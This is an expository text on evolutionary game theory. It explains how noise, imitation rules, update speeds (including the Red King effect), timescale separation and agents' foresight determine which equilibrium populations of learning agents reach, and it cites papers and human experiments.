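Raising s makes stag the better choice over a wider range, but it also greatly increases the loss from abandoning stag. Agents whose mistakes are all equally likely respond only to the first change. With normally distributed errors, the difficulty of a mistake grows with the square of the loss, so agents with these errors are the first to switch to stag as s rises.

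At s = 5 the three rules agree, but another noisy best response rule could still select stag. Hare is not stochastically dominant, because it never beats stag by more than 2, whereas stag beats hare by 3 when everyone hunts stag. Hare passes the test for stochastic dominance when s is below 4, and stag passes when s is above 8. Between these values, we need to know how agents err to predict which equilibrium they reach.

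Agents that imitate each other can be harder still to predict. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* compares two imitation rules in a game where a safe strategy has a payoff of 2 and a risky one has a payoff of 1 + 2x when a share x of the population plays it. Under the first rule, an agent that meets someone playing the other strategy copies it with a probability proportional to that strategy's payoff. Under the second, the probability is proportional to 4 minus the agent's own payoff. In a large population, the two rules produce the same behavior over any limited period because the net rate of switching between the strategies is the same. But in the long run, the first rule selects the safe strategy and the second selects the risky one.

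The long run depends on the ratio of the switching rates, not on their difference. The risky strategy has a payoff of 1.5 at x = 1/4 and 2.5 at x = 3/4. Under the first rule, the ratio of the rate towards risky to the rate towards safe is 1.5 to 2 at x = 1/4 and 2.5 to 2 at x = 3/4. These multiply to 3.75 to 4, which favours safe. Under the second rule, the ratios are 2 to 2.5 and 2 to 1.5, which multiply to 4 to 3.75 and favour risky. The differences are the same under both rules, so watching such a population for a while and fitting its average movement would not reveal which equilibrium it favours in the long run.

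### Update rates that depend on the state

Timing can have the same effect as noise. Agents with fixed but unequal update rates leave the long-run distribution of a potential game unchanged, but this is no longer true if the rates depend on the state. Suppose logit agents update one at a time, and all of them update at rate r(s) when the population is in state s. The share of time spent in s is then proportional to

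exp(beta × potential at s) / r(s).

Slowing everyone down in one state doesn't change who updates next or what they choose. The population passes through the same states in the same order, but it waits 1/r(s) times as long in each. In the two-agent coordination game at beta = 2, agents that update a tenth as often at (A,A) spend most of their time there:

| | Same rate everywhere | A tenth of the rate at (A,A) |
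|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | 85.3% | 41.8% |
| (A,A) | 11.5% | 56.6% |
| Mismatch | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Such a slowdown is plausible if agents reconsider less often when things are going well. It also makes the measured frequency of (A,A) depend on how the data are recorded. (A,A) would still make up 11.5% of the entries in a log with one entry per update, but 56.6% in a log with one entry per minute.

The effect disappears as the noise vanishes. The potential is 1 higher at (B,B) than at (A,A), which makes (B,B) exp(beta) times as likely when the update rates are equal. This advantage grows without limit as beta rises, while the slowdown at (A,A) multiplies the relative likelihood of (A,A) by ten whatever beta is. Agents with the slowdown spend 15.5% of their time at (A,A) when beta = 4, but only 0.3% when beta = 8. For (A,A) to stay more likely than (B,B), the ratio of the update rates would have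 to grow with exp(beta). Rates that may vary that much can select either equilibrium, just as unrestricted mistake rates can.

In a group of 30 at beta = 2, all B is about ten trillion times as likely as all A, so slowing everyone down tenfold at all A hardly matters. The result changes if each agent's rate depends on its own strategy. Suppose A players update a tenth as often as B players. An agent that picks B by mistake then corrects it quickly, but one that picks A by mistake keeps it for a long time. Each A player makes all A ten times as likely relative to all B, which comes to a factor of 10^30 for the whole group, so the population spends nearly all its time close to all A. All B becomes more likely again only when beta is above about 4.6. Blume proved that even this difference in rates has no effect on selection in the limit as noise goes to zero, but at realistic noise levels it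 can decide the outcome.

### How long the population has to wait

Even with the right kind of noise, the selected equilibrium may never appear. Suppose 30 agents all start on A, all update in every period, and each errs with probability 0.05. At least ten have to err in the same period to move the group to all B, because otherwise everyone returns to A in the next period. The chance of ten or more mistakes in a given period is about 1 in 860,000. If agents count themselves when they calculate the share on A, it takes at least 11 mistakes, and the chance falls to about 1 in 9 million.

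The wait grows very quickly with the size of the group. The table assumes that agents don't count themselves and that a period lasts half an hour.

| Agents | Mistakes needed in one period | Chance per period | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 22 hours |
| 30 | 10 | 1 in 860,000 | 49 years |
| 60 | 20 | 1 in 175 billion | 10 million years |

Agents that update one at a time reach all B sooner, because a group of 30 gets 30 chances per round to cross the dividing line. But if each agent updates every half hour on average, the group still takes a little over nine years to reach all B.

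Arieli and Young note in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that several decentralized learning methods reach a Nash equilibrium quickly in games with a potential, while methods for games in general are usually very slow. However, the equilibrium a population reaches quickly may not be the selected one. The group at all A takes so long to leave because it is already at an equilibrium.

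Making mistakes rarer at one equilibrium can change which equilibrium is selected, but it also makes the population slower to leave that equilibrium. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, give an example with three agents that update together. Leaving the risk-dominant equilibrium takes three mistakes, and leaving the other takes one. If agents err in 0.9% of updates at the risk-dominant equilibrium and in one of every ten million at the other, they spend 71% of their time at the other. But they leave the risk-dominant equilibrium only about once in 1.4 million periods and the other about once in 3.3 million.

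### What shortens the wait

More noise can greatly shorten the wait. If the 30 agents that update one at a time err 10% of the time instead of 5%, the average wait falls from nine years to about 12 days. They still spend billions of times as long at all B as at all A, so all B remains a clear prediction. Kreindler and Young (2013) showed in *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection* that a population in which everyone interacts with everyone can converge quickly when the noise is fairly small but not extremely small.

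For logit agents in the coordination game, the long wait disappears when beta is below about 3.1. Agents who start at all A then make mistakes so often that even a very large population drifts towards B without a rare run of them. At beta = 2, about 90% of the population is on B after each agent has updated about six times, and the share settles at about 98%.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez (2022) prove in *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems* that adding some noise to a simple rule, in which agents choose according to the payoffs they have experienced, can quickly lead to efficient coordination.

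Local interaction also shortens the wait. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) concluded that history largely determines play in large populations that match at random, whereas noise may determine it when agents interact with a few neighbours. In the ring described earlier, one mistake can start a spread of B, so if 5% of updates are mistakes, B soon starts spreading from places all around the ring. After about ten updates per agent, most agents play B, whether the ring has 30 members or three million.

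Ellison later showed that intermediate resting states also shorten the wait, because waiting for six mistakes and then another six takes far less time than waiting for 12 at once.

Agents that become less noisy over time may never finish moving from one equilibrium to another. Bergin and Lipman describe a result by Blume in which the mistake rate in a state falls quickly with the number of visits to it. States that the population visits often early on, by chance, then become very hard to leave, so several long-run outcomes are possible.

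### Large populations, long times and little noise

If the number of agents is fixed, the noise eventually determines where the population spends its time. But over any fixed length of time, a large enough population closely follows its expected movement from its starting point. A prediction for "a large population in the long run" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which is larger, the population or the time.

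A similar problem arises when the population grows and the noise vanishes. The order of these two limits doesn't matter for noisy best responses in two-strategy games, but it can matter for imitation. Sandholm describes 100 agents in a hawk-dove game whose only equilibrium has two thirds of them claiming the prize. The agents copy successful opponents and occasionally switch at random. When the random switching rate is 0.1, the share claiming stays around 64%. At a rate of 10^−5, all 100 agents claim at once about 5% of the time. At 10^−7, they do so 83% of the time, although any agent would then gain by yielding.

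The population gets stuck because agents can copy only strategies that others are using. Occasionally, the last agent that yields switches to claiming by chance, and then only a random switch can bring yielding back. If random switches are extremely rare, the population spends most of its time with everyone claiming. In a larger population, yielding disappears by chance much less often, so random switches have to be rarer still to have this effect. The two limits no longer conflict if one agent always claims and another always yields, because the others can then always copy either strategy.

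### When to use the long-run prediction

Ellison et al. (2016) point out that a long-run outcome matters only if a population of the relevant size reaches it in a reasonable time. To check this, one needs the average wait W before the population leaves its current equilibrium for the selected one, and the time T for which the payoffs, the agents and the way they err will stay roughly the same. For AI agents, T may end when the model is replaced or its instructions change.

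The chance that the population has moved by time T is about 1 − exp(−T/W). If T is several times W, the long-run prediction applies. If T is a small fraction of W, the population will probably stay at the equilibrium whose basin of attraction it started in. For T in between, it is best to give the probability. The 30 agents that update one at a time have about a 10% chance of leaving all A within a year if they err 5% of the time, and almost certainly leave within a year if they err 10% of the time.

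Even when T is long enough, the long-run prediction requires mistake rates and update rates measured near both equilibria if neither strategy is stochastically dominant, if agents imitate, or if their update rates depend on how well they are doing.

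## Working out who gains when agents update at different speeds

In the coordination game, both agents prefer (A,A) to (B,B). In hawk-dove they disagree about which equilibrium is better, because each prefers the one where it claims the prize. A difference in how often the agents update, or in how much they change at each update, can decide who gets it.

Updating faster can help or hurt an agent, depending on how both agents start. Suppose two best-responding agents update one at a time, and agent 1 makes 80% of the updates. If both start by yielding, the first to update claims the prize and keeps it, so agent 1 wins 80% of the time. If both start by claiming, the first to update yields the prize to the other, so agent 1 wins only 20% of the time.

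### Two populations with different speeds

The same thing happens in large populations, but more gradually. Suppose each agent plays hawk-dove against random members of the other population. A share x of population 1 and a share y of population 2 are hawks, who claim the prize. An agent does better as a hawk if the share of hawks in the other population is below a balance point x*, and better as a dove if it is above. With the payoffs used so far, a hawk in population 1 earns 1 − 2y more than a dove, so x* is 1/2.

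The replicator equation is a common model of how such shares change. A strategy spreads faster the more it outperforms the alternative, and it can only spread from agents that already use it, as when agents imitate successful members of their own population. If x′ and y′ are the rates at which the shares change, then

x′ = a x(1 − x)(x* − y)

y′ = b y(1 − y)(x* − x).

The speeds a and b combine how often agents update with how strongly they respond to payoffs. To find out who wins, divide the first equation by the second and collect the terms in x on one side:

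b (x* − x) / (x(1 − x)) dx = a (x* − y) / (y(1 − y)) dy.

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

b G(x) − a G(y), where G(z) = x* ln z + (1 − x*) ln(1 − z),

never changes along a path. The boundary between the two basins of attraction consists of the paths that run into the balance point, so on the boundary this quantity equals (b − a) G(x*). G has its maximum at x*, and close to it G(z) is about G(x*) − (z − x*)² / (2x*(1 − x*)). Substituting this gives b(x − x*)² = a(y − x*)². One solution is the boundary:

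x − x* = √(a/b) × (y − x*).

The other solution has a minus sign and describes the paths that lead away from the balance point towards the two equilibria.

If population 1 adapts four times as fast as population 2, then a = 4b and the square root is 2. When both populations start slightly below the balance point, where playing hawk gives the higher payoff, population 1 wins unless it starts more than twice as far below as population 2. When both start slightly above, where playing dove gives the higher payoff, population 1 wins only if it starts more than twice as far above as population 2.

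The boundary is curved further from the balance point, but the conserved quantity still gives exact answers. With x* = 1/2, suppose both populations start with 20% hawks. When the fast population reaches 50%, the slow one has only reached 23%. From then on, members of the slow population do better as doves, so its hawks die out and the fast population gets the prize. If both start with 80% hawks, the slow population still has 77% when the fast one falls to 50%. Members of the slow population then do better as hawks, so the slow population gets the prize.

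The square root comes from the replicator equation. If agents instead switch straight to best responses, with a fixed fraction of each population updating at any moment, the factor near the balance point is a/b, or 4 in this example. Speed then has a larger effect, but it still helps and hurts in the same places.

### The Red King effect

In a mutualism, two species benefit each other, but their interests may conflict over how to divide the benefit. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that the species that evolves more slowly tends to get the larger share. When species compete, by contrast, biologists have long argued that fast evolution is an advantage. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

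In their model, each species can be generous or selfish. Two generous partners earn 1.5 each. A selfish partner earns 2 from a generous one, which still gets 1, and two selfish partners earn nothing. If we count selfish agents as hawks, the balance point is 1/3. More of the possible starting points therefore lie in the region where both species have too many hawks, and there the slower one wins. If every combination of starting shares is equally likely, the conserved quantity gives the following chances:

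| How much faster the fast species adapts | Chance that the slow species wins |
|---|---|
| Same speed | 50% |
| 3 times | 56% |
| 8 times | 60% |
| Without limit | 67% |

The advantage has a limit because an extremely fast species finishes adapting before the slow one changes. The outcome then depends only on whether the slow species starts with more than a third hawks, which is true of two thirds of its possible starting shares. In general, the slow species' chance approaches 1 − x*.

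With the hawk-dove payoffs used so far, x* is 1/2 and speed gives neither side an advantage on average. If each agent lost 3 units in a fight instead of 1, x* would fall to 1/4, and a very slow population would win from up to 75% of starting points. If each lost only a third of a unit, x* would be 3/4 and the fast population would have this advantage. Whether speed helps therefore depends on how bad a fight would be and on where the populations are likely to start, which is not random if, for example, one of them has always been generous.

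Later work found other ways to move the balance point. In *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) kept the benefit and cost the same but let 20 individuals interact at once, and one generous individual was enough to produce the benefit for all. Being selfish is then attractive until about 94% of the others are selfish, so the faster species wins from most starting points. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) added a collective reward that grows with the number of cooperators. A large enough reward moves the balance point back, and the slower species gains again. They also found that if the two species differ in payoffs or in how many individuals take part, the balance point alone is no longer enough to determine who gains, so they had to simulate the basins.

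### Bargaining between groups of unequal size

Justin Bruner applied the idea to social groups. If people meet at random, a minority member deals with the majority far more often than a majority member deals with the minority. In a population of 18 majority members and 2 minority members, a minority member's partner comes from the majority 95% of the time, while a majority member's partner comes from the minority 11% of the time. Minority members therefore learn faster how to deal with the other group, even if everybody has the same abilities and preferences.

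O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, tested this in simulations of a bargaining game. Two agents divide 10 units, each demanding a low, medium or high amount. The medium demand is always 5, and the low and high demands sum to 10. If the two agents' demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing. Each agent remembers the last several demands it met from each group and chooses the best response to them. In simulations with 20 agents, a memory of ten encounters and possible demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the larger group became more likely to end up with the high share as it grew from 50% to 90% of the population.

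The size of the demands decides whether fast learning is a disadvantage. Suppose the other group starts by making all three demands equally often. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, the low demand is always compatible and earns 4, while the medium one earns 3.3 on average and the high one earns 2. A fast learner therefore starts by demanding little, and the slower group learns to take advantage of this. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, the low demand earns only 2, less than the high one's average of 2.7. O'Connor found that the effect reversed when the low demand was 1 or 2, so that the fast-learning minority did better. The reversed effect was weaker because most of those runs ended in an equal split.

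Several realistic changes favoured the majority. Risk-averse agents prefer a small but certain share, so the minority moved towards low demands sooner. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, this turned the minority's advantage into a disadvantage. O'Connor also gave agents some probability of making a high demand when they first met the other group. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a 90% majority, raising this probability meant that the majority got 7 in about 85% of runs, up from 20%.

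Group size matters here only if it makes one group adapt faster. O'Connor notes that the effect disappears in a model where the same fraction of each group switches to a best response in every period, because both groups then adapt at the same speed. A group can also adapt faster for reasons other than its size. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how researchers agree on the order of authors. In this model, senior researchers adapt faster when they contribute more, because they then lose more from a failed collaboration. They tend to accept a rule that secures the collaboration but may not list them first.

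Amadae and Watts (2023), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, studied the hawk-dove game between a majority and a minority. The majority did better when losses from conflict were large and the minority when they were small, as the position of the balance point predicts.

Evidence about real groups is more limited. In a laboratory experiment with 112 participants, those in the minority received less than those in the majority. But Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, argues that neither such experiments nor the models' resemblance to real bargaining strongly supports the models as an explanation of discrimination. The models show that unequal learning speeds could produce unequal norms, but attributing a particular norm to this cause would require knowing how fast the groups learned and what they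 demanded at the start.

### When one agent learns much faster

If the gap in speed is large enough, we can simplify the problem by treating the slow agent's strategy as fixed, letting the fast agent finish learning, and only then moving the slow agent a little. Mathematicians call this a two-timescale analysis. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, state a theorem that justifies it under the following main conditions:

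- Both learning rates shrink over time, slowly enough that the agents can still travel any distance but fast enough for random errors to average out.
- The slow learning rate divided by the fast one goes to zero.
- For every fixed strategy of the slow agent, the fast agent's learning leads to the same point from any start, and this point doesn't jump when the slow agent's strategy changes slightly.

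For example, the slow agent's learning rate in round n could be 1/n and the fast agent's 1/n^0.7. The fast agent then moves about 8 times as far per round after 1,000 rounds and 63 times as far after a million. If the fast agent is always four times as fast, the second condition fails, though the simplification may still be a fair approximation. Exact best responses in hawk-dove break the third condition because the fast agent switches abruptly at the balance point, whereas a noisy best response such as logit changes smoothly. The third condition also fails if the fast side is a whole population whose members play the coordination game among themselves, because they could settle on either A or B.

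Unequal speeds can also help play settle. Leslie and Collins proved that agents who each learn at a different rate converge in two-player games that are zero-sum or have a common payoff. They also converge in a matching-pennies game with more than two players and in a variant of rock-paper-scissors, where agents learning at equal speeds can fail to converge. Convergence here means reaching a point where each agent's strategy is a noisy best response to the others' strategies.

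A slow agent facing a fast one resembles the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other best-responds. But being slow is not enough to earn a leader's payoff. Suppose two producers choose how much to sell, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total amount. In equilibrium each sells 4 and earns 16. If producer 1 is slow but treats its rival's output as fixed when adjusting its own, it still ends up at 4. If producer 1 instead anticipates that its rival will sell half a unit less for every extra unit producer 1 sells, it sells 6 and earns 18, while the rival sells 3 and earns 9.

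*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) builds this calculation into the leader's learning rule. The follower adjusts in the direction that raises its payoff against the leader's current strategy. The leader moves more slowly and follows the total derivative of its payoff, which includes the effect of its changes on the follower's response. A stable end point is only a local optimum for the leader, so a leader that starts in the wrong place can still get stuck at a poor one. In hawk-dove, say the leader claims with probability y and the follower best-responds. If y is below 1/2, the follower claims and the leader earns −y, so the leader gradually lowers y until it always yields and earns 0. If y is above 1/2, the follower yields and the leader earns 1 + y, so the leader gradually raises y until it always claims and earns 2. A leader that starts at 40% would have to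 jump past 1/2 to reach the higher payoff.

Whether leading is worth it depends on the game:

| Game | A leader's best choice | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | A | 4 | 4 |
| Hawk-dove | Claim | 2 | 0 |
| Matching pennies, if the follower sees the coin | Either side | −1 | 1 |

In games of pure conflict, following is never worse than leading. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) examines a less obvious case, where an organization scores people who adapt to its scoring rule. The organization can choose whether to lead or follow by changing how often it updates the rule. In two common learning problems, both sides can prefer that the people lead, although most research assumes that the organization leads.

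Changing which agent leads can also change which equilibrium the agents reach. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) gives a two-agent example and suggests that some learning methods may have performed poorly because their designers fixed the order of decisions in advance.

Recent work on machine learning uses the same separation of speeds inside a single system. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves convergence to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, if the gradients change smoothly and the learning problem meets a weak form of convexity. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the fast follower is a running estimate of the error in the leader's gradient. Such a follower has no interests that could conflict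 with the leader's, so these results concern whether learning converges rather than who gains.

### From the first equilibrium to the long run

This seems to contradict the earlier result that fixed update rates don't affect the long-run behavior of logit agents in potential games. For example, in hawk-dove, where the potential is equally high at both equilibria, two equally noisy agents that update one at a time hold the prize equally often in the long run, even if one makes 80% of the updates.

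The two results describe different periods. At beta = 8, if both agents start by yielding, the faster one gets the prize first about 80% of the time. It then keeps the prize for an average of about 9,300 updates before mistakes cause the prize to pass to the other agent. Speed affects which equilibrium comes first, but does not make one last longer than the other.

In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in two populations of 50 that reproduce with occasional mutations. They used the payoffs from Bergstrom and Lachmann's model and made one population's generations ten times as long. After 50 generations, the slower population was ahead from more than half of the starting points. After 50,000 generations, its advantage had almost disappeared, and they proved that it vanishes when mutations are rare and the populations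 are otherwise alike.

How strongly a population responds to payoffs matters in the long run, and it can work in the opposite direction. Veller and colleagues raised one population's strength of selection from 0.15 to 0.16, keeping the payoffs the same and using 100 members in each population. This increased the ratio of time spent at that population's preferred equilibrium to time spent at the other by 35%. Varying generation times over ten orders of magnitude had a smaller effect.

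Suppose two logit agents update equally often and each loses 3 in a fight. Agent 1 has a beta (the strength of its response to payoffs) of 3, and agent 2 has a beta of 2. The agent holding the prize loses only 1 if it yields by mistake, while the other loses 3 if it claims the prize by mistake, so most changes of equilibrium begin when the holder yields. Agent 1 makes this mistake less often, so it holds the prize about 2.6 times as long as agent 2. In the short run, however, its higher beta would have made it quicker to back down from a conflict.

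How much agents remember can also have a lasting effect on who gains. O'Connor describes a bargaining model by Young in which the group that remembers less past play gets the smaller share at the stochastically stable equilibrium. A few mistaken demands are more likely to change that group's behavior because they make up more of what it remembers. An AI agent that adapts to its last five negotiations could therefore be at a lasting disadvantage against one that uses its last 500, even if both update equally often.

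Veller and colleagues estimate that in mutualisms the time a population takes to leave its first equilibrium grows exponentially with population size multiplied by selection strength. In large populations that respond strongly to payoffs, the starting shares and update speeds therefore determine which side gets the better outcome. In small or noisy populations that change equilibrium many times, update speeds matter much less than how often each side makes mistakes and how much evidence it needs before changing strategy.

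## Allowing for agents that foresee later updates

So far, each updating agent has responded only to what the others are doing now. At (B,B) in the coordination game, such an agent keeps B, because switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. But if it knows that the other agent will soon update and match it, it may switch and accept 0 for a while to earn 4 afterwards. Economists call agents myopic if they consider only current play. A foresighted agent also considers that its choice binds it until its next update and that others may react before then.

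### Taking turns with identical payoffs

*Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) studies pure coordination games, in which all agents have the same payoffs. Suppose two agents each earn 4 if both play A, 2 if both play B, and 0 if they mismatch. They take turns updating forever, and they value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, with δ below 1. Each agent's plan must be optimal after every possible history, which rules out threats that the agent would not carry out.

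The argument works backwards from (A,A):

1. Nobody leaves (A,A). Let W be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium could give from there, with later periods weighted less. The agent whose turn it is can keep A, which earns 4 now and at least W from the next period on. W is therefore at least 4(1 − δ) + δW, which means that W is at least 4, the highest payoff in the game.
2. An agent facing an A player chooses A, because this secures 4 in every period from then on.
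3. An agent at (B,B) can therefore switch to A, earn 0 for one period and earn 4 afterwards, which averages 4δ. Staying at B forever averages 2, so the agent switches if δ is above 1/2.

The first step requires identical payoffs. An agent would leave (A,A) only to avoid a punishment for staying. But the punisher would suffer the same loss, so it would punish only to avoid an even harsher punishment, and so on. Payoffs can't fall forever, so the threats fail. Lagunoff and Matsui note that this reasoning fails if agents care only about their average payoff over unlimited time, because each further loss could then be arbitrarily small.

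If the agents update together, both playing B forever is an equilibrium however patient they are, because neither can show the other that it has chosen A before the other chooses. Patient agents can also sustain any average payoff between 2 and 4. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. In a repeated game, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

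Lagunoff and Matsui's result extends to any number of agents and to Poisson clocks, as long as no two agents update together. But agents in larger groups must be more patient. If 30 agents take turns and everyone earns 0 until all of them agree, the first agent to leave B earns nothing for 29 periods. It switches only if 4δ²⁹ > 2, which requires δ to be above 0.976.

### When interests differ

In the coordination game used throughout, a B player earns 3 against an A player, who earns 0. This difference is enough to make (B,B) an equilibrium again. Suppose two agents take turns and both plan to choose B whatever happens. An agent facing B has no reason to try A, because the other won't follow. If an agent did face A, it could earn 4 now by choosing A, but it would get 0 in the next period, when the other switches to B. Choosing B would earn it 3 now and 2 next, which is better if δ is above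 1/2. If δ is below 1/2, agents at (B,B) also stay there, because even a certain 4 from the next period on would not make up for earning 0 instead of 2 now.

Yoon (2001), in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*, proved that this is typical. If no agent's payoffs are a rescaled version of another's, and every agent gets to update within some bounded time, then sufficiently patient agents can sustain the same wide range of payoffs under any order of updates. In Yoon's proof, the other agents punish a deviator by holding it to its minimum payoff for a while. They may have to wait for their turns to start punishing, and the deviator may update again in the meantime, so each repeated offence lengthens the punishment. Agents that help to punish do better afterwards than agents that refuse.

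The two results are consistent when we account for the order of moves in calculating the lowest payoff that others can force on an agent. *Repeated Games with Asynchronous Moves* (Wen, 2002) and *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games* (Yoon, 2003) both define such a minimum. In the game with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, Yoon's minimum is 2 if the agents update together and 4 if they take turns. The order of updates can raise the minimum this way only when some agents have equivalent payoffs.

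Moderate patience can still help when payoffs differ somewhat. Lagunoff and Matsui considered games in which one outcome is best for everybody. If the second-highest payoff is less than 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest, there is a middle range of δ in which only the best outcome survives. Agents then care enough about the future to tolerate a mismatch, but not so much that the threat of punishment could drive them away from the best outcome. The coordination game fails this condition because 3 is 75% of the way from 0 to 4.

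### Updates before a deadline

*Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) models interactions with a deadline. Agents prepare actions, watch each other and change their plans at random times until then, and only their last plans count.

Agents that foresee later updates can cooperate even in a game they play only once. The two producers from the Stackelberg example each sell 4 and earn 16 in equilibrium, but if each sold 3, both would earn 18. Suppose both can change their plans whenever a shared Poisson clock rings before a deadline, and any deviation makes both plan 4 from the next ring on. A deviation then raises a producer's profit only if the clock doesn't ring again before the deadline. This becomes more likely as the deadline approaches, so the producers have to reduce the temptation to deviate by gradually raising their plans towards 4.

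A differential equation describes the best plan of this kind. The producers plan 3 while they expect more than about 1.09 further rings. When they expect a smaller number n, each plans 4 − 16(exp(n/18) − 1). They earn 17.43 on average, or 97% of what they would earn under full cooperation. Kamada and Kandori also gave 97% for quantity competition in a 2018 version of their work. This cooperation requires small adjustments. In a prisoner's dilemma with only two actions and asynchronous updates, both agents defect at the deadline.

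### Common interests before a deadline

*Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) studies two agents with independent Poisson clocks and a finite number of strategies. If one outcome is best for both and the deadline is far enough away, they almost certainly reach it, even if another equilibrium is risk-dominant. Their payoffs don't have to be identical, because the deadline rules out endless chains of punishment.

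Suppose both agents in the coordination game update at the same rate. Close to the deadline, each matches the other. An agent that plays A against B gets 0 if nobody updates again. Otherwise, the next update is equally likely to switch the other agent to A, for a payoff of 4, or the first agent back to B, for a payoff of 2. The expected payoff from playing A is therefore 3 times the probability of another update. This exceeds the payoff of 2 from playing B when that probability is above two thirds, which happens when each agent expects more than 0.55 further updates.

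Before that point, every agent that updates chooses A. If both agents start at B, they finish at (A,A) about 89% of the time when they expect three updates each, and about 98% of the time when they expect five. Myopic logit agents with the same payoffs spend most of their time at (B,B).

The agents must be able to see each other's plans, and they must update separately. If they could only update together, choosing B every time would still be an equilibrium.

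### Opposing interests before a deadline

Calcagno and colleagues proved that, except in exact ties, the deadline also selects a single equilibrium when two agents prefer different ones, as in hawk-dove. If the payoffs are symmetric, the agent that updates less often gets the equilibrium it prefers.

Suppose agent 1 makes 80% of the updates and both agents are claiming shortly before the deadline. An agent that insists on claiming gets 2 if the other yields first, 0 if it later yields first itself, and −1 if nobody updates again. Insisting has a higher expected payoff for agent 2, because agent 1 is four times as likely to get the next update. Agent 2 prefers to insist when the two expect more than 0.49 further updates in total, while the threshold for agent 1 is 1.25. Agent 1 foresees this and yields, so with enough time before the deadline, agent 2 almost always gets the prize. If the same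 agents were myopic and both started by yielding, agent 1 would usually win.

Payoffs can outweigh the difference in update speed. If agent 1 lost half a unit in a fight while agent 2 lost a whole unit, agent 1 would win unless it updated more than twice as often as agent 2. Calcagno and colleagues compare this to bargaining, where a party is helped by losing less from disagreement and by being able to commit to a proposal.

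### Why larger groups are different

With two agents, one switch to A is enough to make A the other's best response. With three, an agent that switches first may need two others to follow, and one of them may prefer to go the other way. Calcagno and colleagues therefore add a condition for larger groups. They measure each agent's loss relative to the best outcome as a share of its worst possible loss, and define K as the largest ratio between two agents' shares in any one outcome. If n agents update equally often, the best outcome is certain to prevail, given enough time, when K is below (n − 1)/(n − 2). This limit is 2 for three agents and about 1.04 for 30. In the coordination game with 30 agents, K is 7.25, so their theorem doesn't guarantee that the group reaches all A.

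Matsui and Matsuyama (1995), in *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection*, studied the opposite extreme, a population so large and anonymous that no single agent affects anyone else's behavior. Agents meet at random and update their strategies at times set by independent Poisson clocks. Each agent correctly foresees how the population's strategies will change and chooses the strategy with the highest payoff until its next update.

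Suppose everyone is at B and expects every agent that updates from now on to choose A. The share on A would then rise gradually, and an agent that updates now must keep its choice for a random time. If it hardly discounts the future, it should expect an average of half the population to be on A during that time. B has the higher payoff against an even split, so the agent stays at B even with the most optimistic belief about others switching to A. If everyone is instead at A and expects all updating agents to choose B, an updating agent faces the same average split and does better by switching to B. Expectations alone can therefore move the population from A to B but not back.

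This is the comparison that defines risk dominance, except that the even split now comes from the timing. *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics* (Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer, 2008) measures friction as the discount rate divided by the update rate. In the coordination game, expectations can move the population to B if friction is below 1. With more friction, agents care mostly about the near future, when most others will still be on A, so they stay on A. Hofbauer and Sorger proved that in symmetric two-player games with a potential, low discount rates favour the state with the highest potential, which is also the state that logit noise selects when agents update one at a time.

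An agent that switches to A in a pair accepts a temporary loss to change what its partner will do. In a large anonymous population, the agent would bear the same loss without leading anyone else to switch. Foresight therefore favours A in pairs with a deadline and B in large populations.

However, a large population at all A doesn't have to leave, because everyone will stay if they expect everyone else to stay. *Fast Equilibrium Selection* (2001) removes this ambiguity by letting payoffs fluctuate randomly. Completely patient agents then reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, but the outcome for impatient agents can still depend on how many play each strategy at the start.

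### Experiments with people

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired students to play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. In one version, they could switch whenever they liked and saw each other's choices immediately. In another, the minute was divided into eight rounds, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each round. Mutual cooperation paid 10, and cooperating against a defector paid 0. The other two payoffs varied. The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation once their behavior had settled, with the predicted share in brackets.

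| Defecting alone pays | Mutual defection pays | Continuous time | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% (97%) | 75% (59%) |
| 18 | 4 | 89% (96%) | 50% (47%) |
| 14 | 8 | 91% (90%) | 0% (0%) |
| 18 | 8 | 81% (87%) | 0% (0%) |

Across all four sets of payoffs, the median was 89% in continuous time and 25% with eight rounds. It was zero when each player made a single choice without seeing the other's.

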